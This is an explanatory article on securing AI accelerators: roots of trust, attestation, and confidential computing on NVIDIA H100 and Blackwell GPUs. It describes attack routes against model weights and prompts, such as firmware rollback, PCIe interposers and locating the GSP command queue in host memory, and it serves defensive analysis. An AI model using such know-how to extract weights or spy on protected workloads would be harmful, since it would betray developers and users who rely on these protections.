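# Hardware security and confidential computing specialists in the protection of AI accelerators

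## What hardware security specialists do, and what an AI chip has to protect

Hardware security is the branch of computer security that deals with chips, circuit boards and the low-level software inside them. Confidential computing, a newer field within it, uses processor features to keep a program's code and data out of reach of whoever runs the machine. Both fields developed through work on bank cards, phones, servers and rented cloud machines. Since 2023, when NVIDIA first offered confidential computing on a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), specialists in these fields have also had AI accelerators to protect. An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, most often a data-centre GPU.

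Much of the value that an AI chip has to protect is in the data it holds while running. A trained model is in practice a file of weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. Users' prompts and the model's answers also pass through the chip. An attacker who controls the hardware or its firmware (the low-level software that runs on the chip's own controllers, below the operating system) can bypass protections enforced by the software above. For that reason NIST, the US standards institute, treats the physical platform as the first layer of any layered defence.

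### Where the specialists come from

People who have built or attacked CPU enclaves work on trusted execution environments (TEEs). A TEE is an area isolated by hardware, whose code and data the machine's operator cannot read, or alter without detection. Intel's SGX, an early TEE, isolates a single process. A confidential virtual machine, such as those of Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, is a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Existing software runs in it with little change, but it has a larger trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the operating system and its services become extra targets, which a smaller TEE would avoid. Much of the specialists' work is debating what the trusted computing base should include.

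Firmware engineers are responsible for how a server starts. Under secure boot, each stage checks the next stage's signature before running it. A server contains far more firmware than its owner usually sees. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) used patents, driver code and intercepted messages to piece together how NVIDIA's H100 GPU works, and described three separate microcontrollers with security functions in that one chip.

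Others come from work on security modules, the sealed devices in which banks and certificate authorities keep their cryptographic keys, or on similar but smaller devices such as smart cards and the trusted platform module (TPM) on a PC's motherboard. They are used to assuming that the attacker has physical access to the device. These devices protect a narrow range of things, though. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), an industry body's reference text, a typical TPM guards keys and signs or encrypts with them, but cannot run arbitrary code or guarantee that the data it receives is correct. A TEE protects both a program and the data it works on.

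Side-channel and fault researchers mostly work on attacks. A side channel leaks information through timing, power use, memory traffic or other effects of a computation, rather than through its output. The Confidential Computing Consortium gives the example of a chip that multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by a secret number, one bit at a time. The chip doubles the point for every bit and also performs an addition if the bit is 1. The additions show up in the chip's power use, so anyone who can measure the power can read off the secret. A dummy addition for every 0 removes the difference. Fault researchers disturb the chip instead, for instance with a dip in voltage, so that it skips a check or makes a revealing mistake. CHES, an academic conference on cryptographic hardware, lists both kinds of attack in its 2026 call for papers, along with tampering and tamper resistance.

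Chip designers address all these concerns with circuits such as encryption engines, fuses that hold a key, and firewalls that block access to a register. They have to get the design right early because, as the Confidential Computing Consortium points out, engineers can often replace a weak cipher in software or firmware, but generally not in hardware.

GPU makers already draw on these trades. NVIDIA says its Turing and Ampere generations have encrypted firmware, firmware revocation and countermeasures against fault injection, and that the later Hopper generation has an on-chip root of trust (the component from which all other checks start). But in the conference talk *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, Egan (2025) complained that vendors and cloud providers were developing protections for AI hardware with limited input from the wider security community. Egan said the areas that needed help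 included key management, the links between chips, and the memory on the device. Egan also assesses the market for such technologies, and so has some reason to see a gap. The field is at least paying some attention to the subject, as the IEEE symposium on hardware security listed "security of AI chips" among its hot topics for May 2026.

### Data at rest, in transit and in use

Data at rest sits in storage, where disk or file encryption protects it. Data in transit crosses a network, where protocols such as TLS, which secures web pages, protect it. Both protections are routine. Data in use is whatever a program is working on in memory or in the processor. Ordinary encryption can't protect it there, because the program has to decrypt the data before it can compute. Confidential computing is meant to protect data in this state. Its standards are still changing, and NIST released a draft of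 *Hardware-Enabled Security* (2026), on confidential computing in the cloud, for comment at the end of May.

To run a trained AI model, a process called inference, a GPU multiplies the numbers that represent the input by the model's weights, layer after layer. It can't do this with numbers under ordinary encryption, because the results wouldn't decrypt to the right products. Homomorphic encryption, a family of ciphers, does allow computation on encrypted values. But the Confidential Computing Consortium rates it low on both speed and the amount of data it can handle, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for AI inference. Confidential computing instead leaves the numbers unencrypted during computation and restricts who can access them.

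Only the arithmetic units strictly need a model's weights in unencrypted form, so how widely the weights are exposed elsewhere is partly a design choice. A CPU running a confidential virtual machine keeps that machine's main memory encrypted, and an engine in the memory controller decrypts data on its way into the processor, as Gu and colleagues explain. The H100 GPU does not encrypt its own memory, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a study of speed and cost, so the weights stay there unencrypted for as long as the model is loaded.

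### The parts of an AI server

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports speed tests on a machine with two Intel CPUs and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, which is fairly representative of current equipment. The GPUs do the arithmetic, while the CPUs run the operating system and, on a cloud machine, the hypervisor, which divides one computer among several virtual machines.

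Each GPU has its own memory. The large data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the processor. Many workstation and cheaper server cards instead use GDDR memory, which consists of separate chips soldered to the circuit board around the GPU. Someone holding the board can reach the connections to GDDR much more easily than those to HBM.

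PCIe is the standard link between a CPU and the devices attached to it, and the GPU receives its programs and data through it. NVLink is NVIDIA's own faster link between GPUs. Large models depend on NVLink because several GPUs have to share the work and constantly exchange results. For example, one model in the tests by Asad and Grunseid has 397 billion weights, which fill about 397 GB at one byte each, but a single B200 has 183 GB of usable memory.

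Outsiders tend to forget the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard with its own memory and network connection. Technicians use it to restart, repair and update machines remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the controller has full access to everything in the server, and that misuse of this access could be catastrophic. They also say that NVIDIA's recent GPUs block the controller from reaching a customer's data, though this is the manufacturer's account of its own product.

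### One weight file on its way to the GPU

Suppose a developer wants to run a model on a rented server without letting the server's owner copy the model. The route below follows the reference design of Pattern Labs and Anthropic and ends at NVIDIA's GPUs.

The file starts out encrypted in cloud storage. A thief who copies it from there can't use it yet, but he can keep it and wait for the key to leak or the cipher to be broken. The key is the weak point. If the cloud provider's key service holds it, an intruder in the developer's administrator account can give himself permission to decrypt the file with one edit to the access policy, and the provider could do the same. Specialists in hardware security modules work on keeping keys where no administrator can extract them.

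Next, a program inside a confidential virtual machine on the server asks for the key. It sends a fresh public key and an attestation, which is a signed report from the chip listing its identity, firmware and current settings. The key service checks the report and sends back the file's key, encrypted so that only this program can decrypt it. An attacker who forged a convincing report would also get the key. This step therefore depends on firmware and secure-boot specialists, because the report is only as trustworthy as the start-up process it describes.

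The program now decrypts the file in the server's main memory. Asad and Grunseid note that on an unprotected machine, the weights would then be exposed to the hypervisor, the host's operating system, another tenant with enough privileges or someone with physical access. A confidential virtual machine prevents software outside its boundary from reading the weights, and the memory chips hold only ciphertext. Enclave specialists work on this protection, while side-channel researchers study what an observer can still infer from timing or memory traffic patterns.

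The weights have to leave that protected memory to reach the GPU, because attached devices cannot read it directly. The program encrypts them again and puts them in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary shared memory from which the GPU fetches them over PCIe. Anyone who controls the host can read the buffer. Someone with physical access to the machine can record the traffic on the PCIe link with an interposer, a device placed between two components to observe or alter the signals between them. Engineers routinely use PCIe analysers of this kind for debugging. This was a real threat before GPUs encrypted the traffic, and Gu and colleagues cite earlier work that showed how to reconstruct a model by snooping on memory and PCIe. Chip designers and enclave specialists share the problem, since the CPU and GPU sides must agree on keys that the host between them cannot obtain.

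Inside the GPU, hardware decrypts the weights and places them in a protected region of its memory. If the chip's firewalls work, host software can no longer reach them. However, the GPU's firmware sits inside the protected boundary, and an open debugging port would also give access to it, so firmware specialists are needed again. Performance counters, which programmers use to tune their code, could reveal what the chip is doing. Nertney and Mandakolathur report that confidential mode switches off both the counters and the JTAG debugging port. An attacker could still try to probe the HBM physically, though Gu and colleagues consider this difficult and likely to wreck the chip. NVIDIA's threat model, which states the attackers and kinds of access the defence should withstand, excludes sophisticated physical attacks. A tamper-resistance specialist would want to know how difficult the probing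 is and how many chips the attacker can afford to wreck.

When the model spans several GPUs, data also crosses NVLink. Hopper GPUs don't encrypt that traffic, but Blackwell GPUs, the next generation, do. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that Blackwell also encrypts HBM. That claim is less certain, because Nertney and Mandakolathur are explicit about NVLink encryption but not about HBM encryption.

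### Three aims, three adversaries

All of this goes by the name of securing AI hardware, but the people who ask for it may want quite different things.

A hospital that sends patient records to a rented AI service wants to hide them from the company that runs the machines. Its adversaries are the cloud operator, including the operator's administrators, and anyone who has broken into the operator's systems. If the hospital does not trust the model's developer, the developer is an adversary too. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) says confidential computing has become more important because organisations have moved their processing out of their own data centres and lost direct control of the data. The model's weights do not have to be secret in this case, since the model could be one that anybody can download.

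A developer that places its model on other people's servers wants to hide the weights from the server operator and outside thieves, and also from the customer when the model runs on the customer's premises. In a 2024 report for the research institute RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues examined what it would take to stop such theft. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a co-author's company, describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, with 38 distinct routes of attack between them. For the most dangerous models, the developer's own staff also count as adversaries, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the developer may wish to keep the weights out of its own direct reach from the start of training.

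A system can protect the model's weights without protecting customers' prompts, or the reverse. In one arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the service provider decrypts the customer's prompt before passing it to the protected model. The provider therefore sees every prompt, although it never sees the weights.

The remaining aim is to prove to an outsider how a chip is used. A government might want evidence of where a chip is or what sort of work it is doing. It might ask for a hardware-enabled mechanism, which is a function in or attached to the chip that verifies or enforces rules about its location or use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes one such design, which adds a "guarantee processor" and a secure enclosure to AI accelerators. Here the adversary is the chip's operator, who may also own the chip and have written the software it runs, so there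 may be no one on site who wants the protection to work.

That changes which attacks matter. The Confidential Computing Consortium aims only to make attacks by the machine's owner not "economically or logically viable". It concedes that states may weigh the costs differently, and it excludes long, invasive attacks such as scraping a chip open or probing it with an electron microscope. This limit is sensible for the hospital, because its cloud provider would risk losing other customers by attacking it. The limit is less suitable when a state has decided to steal model weights, or when an owner wants to break a rule about its own chips, since the owner has them in its building for years and can destroy a few in the attempt. The usual threat model also excludes denial of service. For the hospital a dead server is an outage, but an inspector has to decide how to interpret a chip that has stopped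 reporting.

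## Roots of trust, firmware integrity and attestation

In the weight-file example, the key service released the key based on a signed report, which was only as trustworthy as the start-up process it described. Whoever reads such a report also has to know what values to expect. The chip's manufacturer supplies those values, so the reader has to decide how far to trust the manufacturer.

The root of trust is the component from which all other checks start, and nothing else checks it. In a chip, it usually consists of a short program in read-only memory and a secret or hash in fuses that the manufacturer sets once. Nertney and Mandakolathur name immutability and formal verification (a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification) as its two foundations. Immutability prevents an attacker from changing the root, but it also prevents the manufacturer from repairing it.

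Three mechanisms start from the root of trust:

- Secure boot refuses to run code that lacks a valid signature.
- Measured boot records what ran. Each stage computes a hash of the next one, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the code changes, and adds it to a register that software can extend but not overwrite. If R is the register and H the hash function, the rule is R_new = H(R_old, H(next component)). Code that runs later can't remove its own entry.
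- Attestation reports the record to someone outside. The chip signs the record together with a random number from the person asking, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

Suppose a GPU maker ships version 5 of its firmware, finds a security hole and releases version 6. An attacker who controls the server reinstalls version 5. Secure boot alone accepts it because its signature is genuine. Measured boot records the hash of version 5, but the record stays inside the server, and the attacker's software can send the customer a false one. Attestation gets the real record to the customer, who sees that the GPU is running version 5 and withholds the data.

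If an attacker wrote their own firmware, a GPU without secure boot would run it, and the firmware could overwrite the GPU's flash memory before any customer rejected the attestation report. Attestation without measured boot would identify the chip but give no evidence of what it was running.

### How an H100 starts

In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, a reply gives the H100's boot order as "roughly" an external root of trust, if there is one, then the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP) and a security processor called SEC2. The last three are microcontrollers inside the GPU. Gu and colleagues attribute the reply to an NVIDIA engineer.

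The external root of trust is a separate chip on the circuit board, which Gu and colleagues identify as Microchip's CEC1736. It controls the flash memory that stores the GPU's firmware. It starts first and authenticates the FSP's firmware, which the FSP's boot program, stored in read-only memory, then authenticates again. The engineer considers the external chip more fundamental because it starts everything else.

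According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the FSP starts from read-only memory as soon as the GPU has power, independently of the host CPU. It finishes its own secure boot before the operating system loads the GPU's driver. The driver then sends it a message containing a SHA-384 hash, a 3,072-bit RSA public key, a signature and the memory address of a small program. The FSP checks the signature and starts the program. It must also have a way to verify that the public key is NVIDIA's, which the documentation doesn't describe, since otherwise an attacker could sign their own program and send their own key.

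The small program, which Gu and colleagues call the GSP's first mutable code, prepares the GSP, the processor that initialises the GPU and manages its resources. It copies the GSP's main firmware into GPU memory, checks that too, and starts it. Both pieces of code come with the ordinary driver package, and the driver puts them in unprotected system memory, where the host could tamper with them. The checks therefore have to run on the GPU.

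Finally, the GSP starts SEC2, which NVIDIA uses for confidential computing. The evidence for this step is the forum reply, because Gu and colleagues could not observe the handover inside the chip. On the older Ampere GPUs, SEC2 came first in the chain. In the kernel documentation, SEC2 has no part in starting the GSP on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, which is at least consistent with SEC2 starting last on the H100. But Gu and colleagues infer from NVIDIA's driver code that the GSP can also start through SEC2 on Blackwell, a route the kernel documentation does not show.

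The step from the FSP to the GSP is well documented, and Gu and colleagues also observed the driver performing its part. The role of SEC2 is less certain, and it isn't clear which processor signs the attestation report. The forum reply names the GSP, NVIDIA's patents suggest SEC2, and a 2023 NVIDIA talk assigned attestation to the FSP. In another thread, *About CE and SEC2*, NVIDIA called SEC2 an internal name that it does not document further. Gu and colleagues argue that the choice between FSP and SEC2 doesn't affect security, because both are inside the trusted boundary. That is fair for a customer who has to trust the whole GPU anyway, but a researcher looking for flaws would still want to know which firmware can access the signing key.

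### From a fused key to a verdict

NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into each GPU's fuses during manufacture. At start-up, the GPU combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, so altered firmware should produce a different key. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which signs the attestation reports.

A program called the verifier checks all this, either in the customer's confidential virtual machine or on a remote server. As Gu and colleagues describe it, the verifier first collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the attestation and device identity certificates, and the driver supplies the provisioner, model and root certificates. The verifier replaces the driver's copy of the root certificate with its own, because a compromised driver could otherwise present a false root with a false chain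 beneath it. It also checks the revocation status of each certificate through an online NVIDIA service.

If the certificate chain passes, the verifier requests the report. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a piece of firmware or configuration. It also identifies the driver version and the VBIOS, the firmware in the card's flash memory. The verifier uses these identifiers to download the matching reference integrity manifests from NVIDIA, which generates one with each build of the driver or VBIOS. A manifest is a signed list of the values that a healthy GPU should report. The verifier checks the manifests' certificates and then compares each record with the permitted values. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

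The term "driver" measurement is misleading. In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user was surprised that the check still passed with a modified kernel driver. The reply explained that the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not the driver itself, which runs on the CPU. Because the driver holds keys to the encrypted link with the GPU, a tampered driver could leak data sent over that link. The customer therefore needs a second attestation, from the CPU, that covers the contents of the virtual machine.

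A GPU can also fail attestation when nobody has attacked it. On certain Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA uses fuses to permanently disable faulty memory channels. This changes the GPU's measurements, and drivers before r550.127.05 don't recognise the new values, so the check can fail. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists wrong settings, an altered device, altered software and harmful activity as possible causes of a mismatch. It advises users to reset the device, reload the driver and try again, and to report a persistent failure to the machine's owner, which is a problem if the owner is the suspected attacker.

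### What a valid report proves in hard cases

A valid attestation report proves that the GPU loaded firmware that NVIDIA released, but not that the firmware is free of undiscovered flaws, because the reference value for a flawed build is a hash of the flawed code. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that hardware prevents anyone from modifying the GPU's firmware between loading and the next reset. But malicious input could still make the unmodified code misbehave without changing the hash taken at start-up.

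Flaws of this kind turn up in roots of trust. Intel (2026) claims in its *Platform Security Report* that from 2023 to 2025 AMD reported seven times more vulnerabilities in its root-of-trust firmware than Intel did. Intel is AMD's direct rival, and a company that searches harder will report more, so the ratio is a poor guide to whose firmware is safer. Once a flaw is known, a vendor can revoke the certificate for the affected firmware version. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a list of the fields in an attestation result, includes a warning for certificates that NVIDIA has revoked with the reason "CERT_HOLD". The customer's software has to check for that warning and handle it.

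In a rollback attack, the attacker installs an older version that contains a flaw the vendor has since fixed but whose signature is still valid. A valid attestation report proves which version is running, but a match with the reference values doesn't prove that the version is current. An example on a wiki of the IETF, the internet standards body, shows NVIDIA's reference service still listing driver 535.104.05, which is older than any version in the memory-repair advisory. Customers therefore need to set their own minimum version.

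It is better if the hardware blocks the old version outright. Nertney and Mandakolathur list software rollback among the attacks that NVIDIA aims to stop. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, a Hopper server board with firmware 1.8.0 or later does not support a return to 1.7.1 or earlier. This may mean that the board blocks the change or only that NVIDIA advises against it. Google (2024) states more clearly that the Titan security chips in its servers can revoke old machine code, which also stops its own staff from accidentally reinstalling buggy firmware.

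The consequences of a stolen signing key depend on which key it is. An attacker who can sign firmware can get malicious code through secure boot. The code's hash still won't match NVIDIA's published values, so attestation should detect it, provided that the code that takes the measurement has not been compromised. An attacker who can also sign manifests can produce matching values. With the key that certifies new GPUs, an attacker could create an identity for a GPU that doesn't exist. A program imitating a GPU could then produce an apparently valid report, which would prove only that someone holds a key with NVIDIA's certificate.

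The remedy is revocation. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, an online service checks whether the certificate that signed a manifest is still valid. But this only helps after somebody has noticed the theft. It also does nothing for secure boot directly, since a GPU that has just received power can't consult an online service. (Stealing the attestation key of a single chip is a separate attack, on the hardware.)

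A compromised baseboard management controller poses a different problem because it sits outside the GPU. Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker may use this controller to change the GPU's configuration, and may also reflash the GPU's VBIOS or move the GPU between virtual machines. Despite any such attempt, a valid attestation report proves that the GPU is running firmware with approved values, but it does not cover the controller's own firmware or stop the controller from cutting the GPU's power. To protect the controller, Google puts a Titan chip between it and the flash memory that holds its firmware. The external root of trust on NVIDIA's boards can also attest to itself and the contents of its flash through a separate management route that bypasses the host.

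A valid attestation report is good evidence that a chip is not counterfeit and that nobody replaced its firmware in transit, because a counterfeit lacks a certified key and replaced firmware goes through the same checks as any other. But if someone changed the circuit design before NVIDIA fused the key, NVIDIA would certify the altered chip. The GPU's report also doesn't cover an extra device on the circuit board. Google warns that an attacker can bypass an external root-of-trust chip by tampering with the relatively slow SPI bus, over which such a chip typically reads flash memory. Google therefore also puts a root of trust inside each processor. The H100's double check of the FSP firmware follows the same logic.

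### Closed and open roots of trust

The FSP and SEC2 are closed designs, so outsiders have to infer how they work, as Gu and colleagues did, or rely on NVIDIA's account. Two open projects, Caliptra and OpenTitan, publish the circuit designs of a root of trust so that anyone can inspect them.

Caliptra is a block of circuitry that chip makers can build into a larger processor. Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA founded it in 2022. Its specification deliberately keeps the scope small, which makes it easier for competing companies to adopt the same block. Anyone can contribute to or use the design, but the four founders decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, according to *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation from CHIPS Alliance, which hosts the project. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on Microsoft's infrastructure blog, puts the complete subsystem at 1,640,145 logic gates,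 about 62% of them for cryptography and key handling. Independent firms carry out formal verification, and the project publishes its tests and results.

It is harder to establish which AI accelerators contain Caliptra. In *Caliptra*, written soon after the project's launch, SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to require Caliptra in all processors, network chips and storage controllers for their data centres. In its 2024 account, Google says Caliptra helps to verify firmware on CPUs, GPUs and its own TPU accelerators, but names no models. NVIDIA is a founder of the project, yet the documented boot of its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs begins with the FSP. CHIPS Alliance lists speakers from AMD, Google, Intel, Marvell, Microsoft and NVIDIA for related sessions at an industry summit in October 2026, which shows broad interest among chip makers but doesn't establish that any particular GPU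 contains Caliptra.

OpenTitan began as a complete, separate security chip. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (March 2026) reported that the first version, made by Nuvoton, was on sale in Chromebooks and that Google expected to deploy it in its data centres later that year. In a server, such a chip would protect the board's start-up rather than run inside the accelerator. Another version is designed to be built into larger chips. *OpenTitan*, a page by lowRISC, the non-profit steward of the project, says the chip company Rivos has announced the use of this version in server processors. Neither chip is for sale on the open market. Some of OpenTitan's circuits are also being built into Caliptra.

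Openness has already helped to some extent. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* describes how the German institute worked with the design teams to examine engineering samples and production chips, and how its findings led to several hardening measures. OpenTitan also supports secure boot with SLH-DSA, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. These computers could break the RSA signatures that the H100's FSP checks, and a boot program in read-only memory is difficult to update.

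lowRISC acknowledges that a manufacturer using an open chip design still needs proprietary parts, including the memories and the circuit that generates random numbers. Buyers can read the published design, but they can't tell from it whether the factory built exactly that.

### Relying on one vendor's keys and values

NVIDIA holds the root certificate, runs the revocation service and publishes the reference values. There is a reasonable case for this, since NVIDIA builds the firmware and is therefore best placed to know the correct hashes, and it can withdraw a bad version for everyone at once. Customers also have to trust NVIDIA's silicon anyway, because NVIDIA could put a back door in the circuits that an independent check of the firmware hashes would not reveal.

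That last argument is weaker than it seems, because NVIDIA may be honest and still lose a key, publish a wrong value or receive an order from a government. Since every customer relies on the same set of keys, any of these would be a problem for all of them at once. A foreign government asked to rely on the chips' reports has reason to worry about such orders. Customers also can't easily check NVIDIA's values. The user with the modified driver asked whether the measurements could be reproduced independently, and the reply didn't offer a way to do it.

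Using another company's verifier only partly removes the dependence on NVIDIA. Intel offers one that can evaluate an NVIDIA GPU's evidence locally, but it still obtains the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product that keeps copies of this data on the customer's premises, for sites without internet access. This reduces the dependence on NVIDIA's servers, but customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to use the product, and the reference values still come from NVIDIA.

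The open projects propose a more substantial change called ownership transfer, which lets a chip's owner take control of it and endorse the code it runs. Google says this moves away from co-signing and leaves owners in charge of their own update schedule. This is attractive for a cloud company or an AI developer with its own firmware team. It is much less suitable when the owner is the adversary, such as when a government wants proof of how a company uses its chips, because the owner could endorse firmware that produces false reports. An outside party would also have to hold a key, or at least approve the reference values.

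The dependence is growing as attestation covers larger systems. In NVIDIA's GB200 switch systems, different components keep their identity keys in external roots of trust, internal roots of trust or TPMs, but all the certificates lead back to an NVIDIA authority. An NVIDIA talk at the CC Summit (2026), a confidential computing conference, covered attesting a whole Vera Rubin rack, with dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches, as one trusted system. A customer would need correct reference values for every part before trusting the rack.

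## Confidential computing on data-centre GPUs

A valid attestation report shows the customer that a GPU is running NVIDIA's firmware, but the customer's data must still cross an untrusted host to reach that GPU. GPU confidential computing keeps the host from reading the data in transit or on the GPU by extending the protection of a confidential virtual machine to the GPU and the links that reach it. The GPU can't provide this protection alone. Gu and colleagues point out that the virtual machine holds all the data before the GPU receives it and also controls the GPU's settings, so an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine has in effect broken into the GPU too.

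### From the virtual machine to the GPU

As in the weight-file example, data passes between the driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU through a staging buffer that the host can read. This is safe only if the driver and the GPU encrypt the data first, with keys that the host doesn't have.

The host first switches on the GPU's confidential mode, which takes effect at the next reset. According to NVIDIA, the H100's firmware then wipes the GPU's state and memory and sets up a firewall before enabling the PCIe link, so the host shouldn't be able to use the link before the firewall is up.

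A separate developer mode turns the performance counters back on, and a host could choose this mode to spy on a customer. Normally the driver accepts no work until someone sets a "ready" bit after attestation. NVIDIA (2025) warns in the release notes for its version 580 driver that this bit is already set in developer mode. Attestation will still fail, but a customer who skips it could send data to the GPU without noticing that it is in developer mode.

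Next, the driver and the GPU's GSP set up a session using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for proving a device's identity and agreeing on keys. They perform a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each side sends a public value derived from its own secret number, then combines the value it receives with that secret. Both arrive at the same master secret, which a host that sees only the two public values can't work out. The host could still intercept the exchange and run a separate one with each side, so the driver also has to check the GPU's identity.

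The two sides derive 44 session keys from the master secret. Gu and colleagues group these keys by engine (a unit of the GPU with its own job). Six keys protect traffic with the GSP: one in each direction for commands, one in each direction for memory transfers, and two for reports of memory faults. Another six protect what the virtual machine sends to SEC2, the GPU's security processor. The remaining 32 belong to the copy engines, which move large blocks of data such as model weights. Each of the H100's eight logical copy engines has four keys, one in each direction for user programs and one in each direction for kernel drivers.

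The copy engines use AES-GCM, which encrypts each message and produces a tag that lets the receiver detect any change to it. Each message needs a fresh number called an initialization vector, or IV. Both sides keep a counter for the IV and raise it by one after every message. If the host records a message and sends it again later, the receiver's counter has increased, so the tag no longer matches and decryption fails. All channels on one copy engine share the same keys, but each channel keeps its own counters.

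An initialisation vector (IV) must never repeat under the same key, because repetition weakens the encryption, so the software has to replace the keys from time to time. As of August 2025, NVIDIA's software couldn't do this on Blackwell GPUs or in Hopper's eight-GPU mode. According to the release notes, an application in the eight-GPU mode crashes when it runs out of IVs, and an attacker could keep recording encrypted traffic in the hope of breaking the key. The only way to get new keys in that mode was to shut down the virtual machine and start it again.

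A block of model weights, for example, passes through the staging buffer encrypted with a copy engine's host-to-GPU key. The copy engine checks the block's authentication tag before decrypting it into the protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory. Results return by the same route, encrypted with the GPU-to-host key.

The GPU also has to stop the programs running on it from leaking data. Once a compute engine has accessed the protected region, the hardware blocks it from all memory outside that region, and any attempt to access that memory triggers a fault. A faulty or malicious program therefore can't write a customer's data directly into memory that the host can read. The copy engines can cross the boundary, but they encrypt any data they move out of the protected region.

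A host normally controls a GPU through base address registers (BARs), which make the GPU's control registers and memory appear as ranges of ordinary addresses. In confidential mode, the firewall blocks this route to the protected region and hides most of the control registers, but the host still needs some of them to manage the GPU. When the customer has finished, a reset deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the next customer can use the GPU.

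### Hopper, Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra

NVIDIA's Hopper generation initially offered confidential computing with one GPU per virtual machine. For models that don't fit in an H100's 80 GB of memory, NVIDIA added Protected PCIe, a mode that assigns all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them to one confidential virtual machine. The GPUs still encrypt the data they exchange with the CPU, but NVIDIA left NVLink traffic between GPUs unencrypted to improve performance.

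During inference, GPUs mostly exchange partial results that they combine at each layer, and these results depend on the users' prompts. Someone who could tap NVLink or its switches would therefore probably learn more about the prompts than about the weights. Customers can at least check the switches, because attestation in this mode covers them as well as the GPUs.

Software support for Blackwell's NVLink encryption arrived later than NVIDIA's white paper suggested. In the August 2025 version, Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a mode with up to eight Blackwell GPUs in one virtual machine, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month list a temporary limit of one B200 per virtual machine. NVIDIA has since lifted that limit. According to its 2026 blog post *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the B200 and the newer B300 (Blackwell Ultra) support up to eight GPUs with NVLink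 encryption. Asad and Grunseid also ran models across eight B200s in confidential mode.

Only some of these GPUs encrypt their own memory. NVIDIA leaves the H100's HBM unencrypted because it considers memory inside the package secure against everyday physical attack tools. The RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card, has more exposed memory chips outside the package and encrypts its traffic with them, according to the release notes.

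It is unclear whether the B200 and B300 encrypt their high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The release notes mention memory encryption for the RTX PRO 6000 but not for the B200, and the 2026 blog post doesn't address it. Asad and Grunseid say that data stays encrypted in the B200's memory, but they assumed the system was secure and tested only its speed. NVIDIA didn't announce HBM encryption when it had an obvious opportunity to, which is weak evidence that the B200 lacks it. A buyer worried about physical probing should ask NVIDIA.

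Staging buffers may eventually become unnecessary because a standard called TDISP lets a confidential virtual machine check a device and then give it direct access to private memory. A companion standard, IDE, encrypts the PCIe link in hardware. The CPU and GPU must both support the standards, and any PCIe switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic through. Nertney and Mandakolathur list this as an option for Blackwell but later in the same document describe it as a future one. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's version 590 driver still used only staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell. The first parts of Linux's support for PCIe encryption and device authentication arrived in February 2026. Asad and Grunseid still found staging buffers in use on their B200 server with a version 595 driver.

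### What an H100 still reveals to its host

The most detailed outside check of these mechanisms is a study by Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University, presented at the MLSys conference in 2026. Their server had two AMD processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100s. Its software didn't support confidential mode across several GPUs, so they assigned one H100 to a confidential virtual machine and tested it with drivers from the 550 and 570 series. They added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source kernel drivers and replaced the encryption library that NVIDIA's closed software uses with a version that recorded every call. They also read the shared memory from the host, as an attacker would.

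The first test covered the firewall on the control registers. A program read the H100's entire 16 MB register space four bytes at a time, once in normal mode and once in confidential mode, with about 4.2 million reads in each pass. In normal mode, 7.94% of the fields returned a nonzero value. In confidential mode, only 1,042 fields (0.02%) did, and 99.78% returned zero.

It is hard to say how much those 1,042 fields matter. NVIDIA doesn't document most of its registers, so an outsider can't tell a harmless status reading from one that reveals something about the customer's work. A zero could mean that the firewall is hiding a register or that no register exists at that address. The program only read the fields, so the result doesn't show which ones the host can change. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what the exposed registers do and why the host needs them.

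They then traced six paths by which data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU. The clearest leak was in the commands that the driver sends to the GSP. The GPU and the driver encrypt the content of each command and reply, but leave the surrounding information, such as counters and the positions of messages in the queue, in plain text. An attacker first has to find this queue in the server's memory, which is easy because the first entry in the queue's address table is the table's own address. The attacker can check each page of memory for a number that matches the page's own location.

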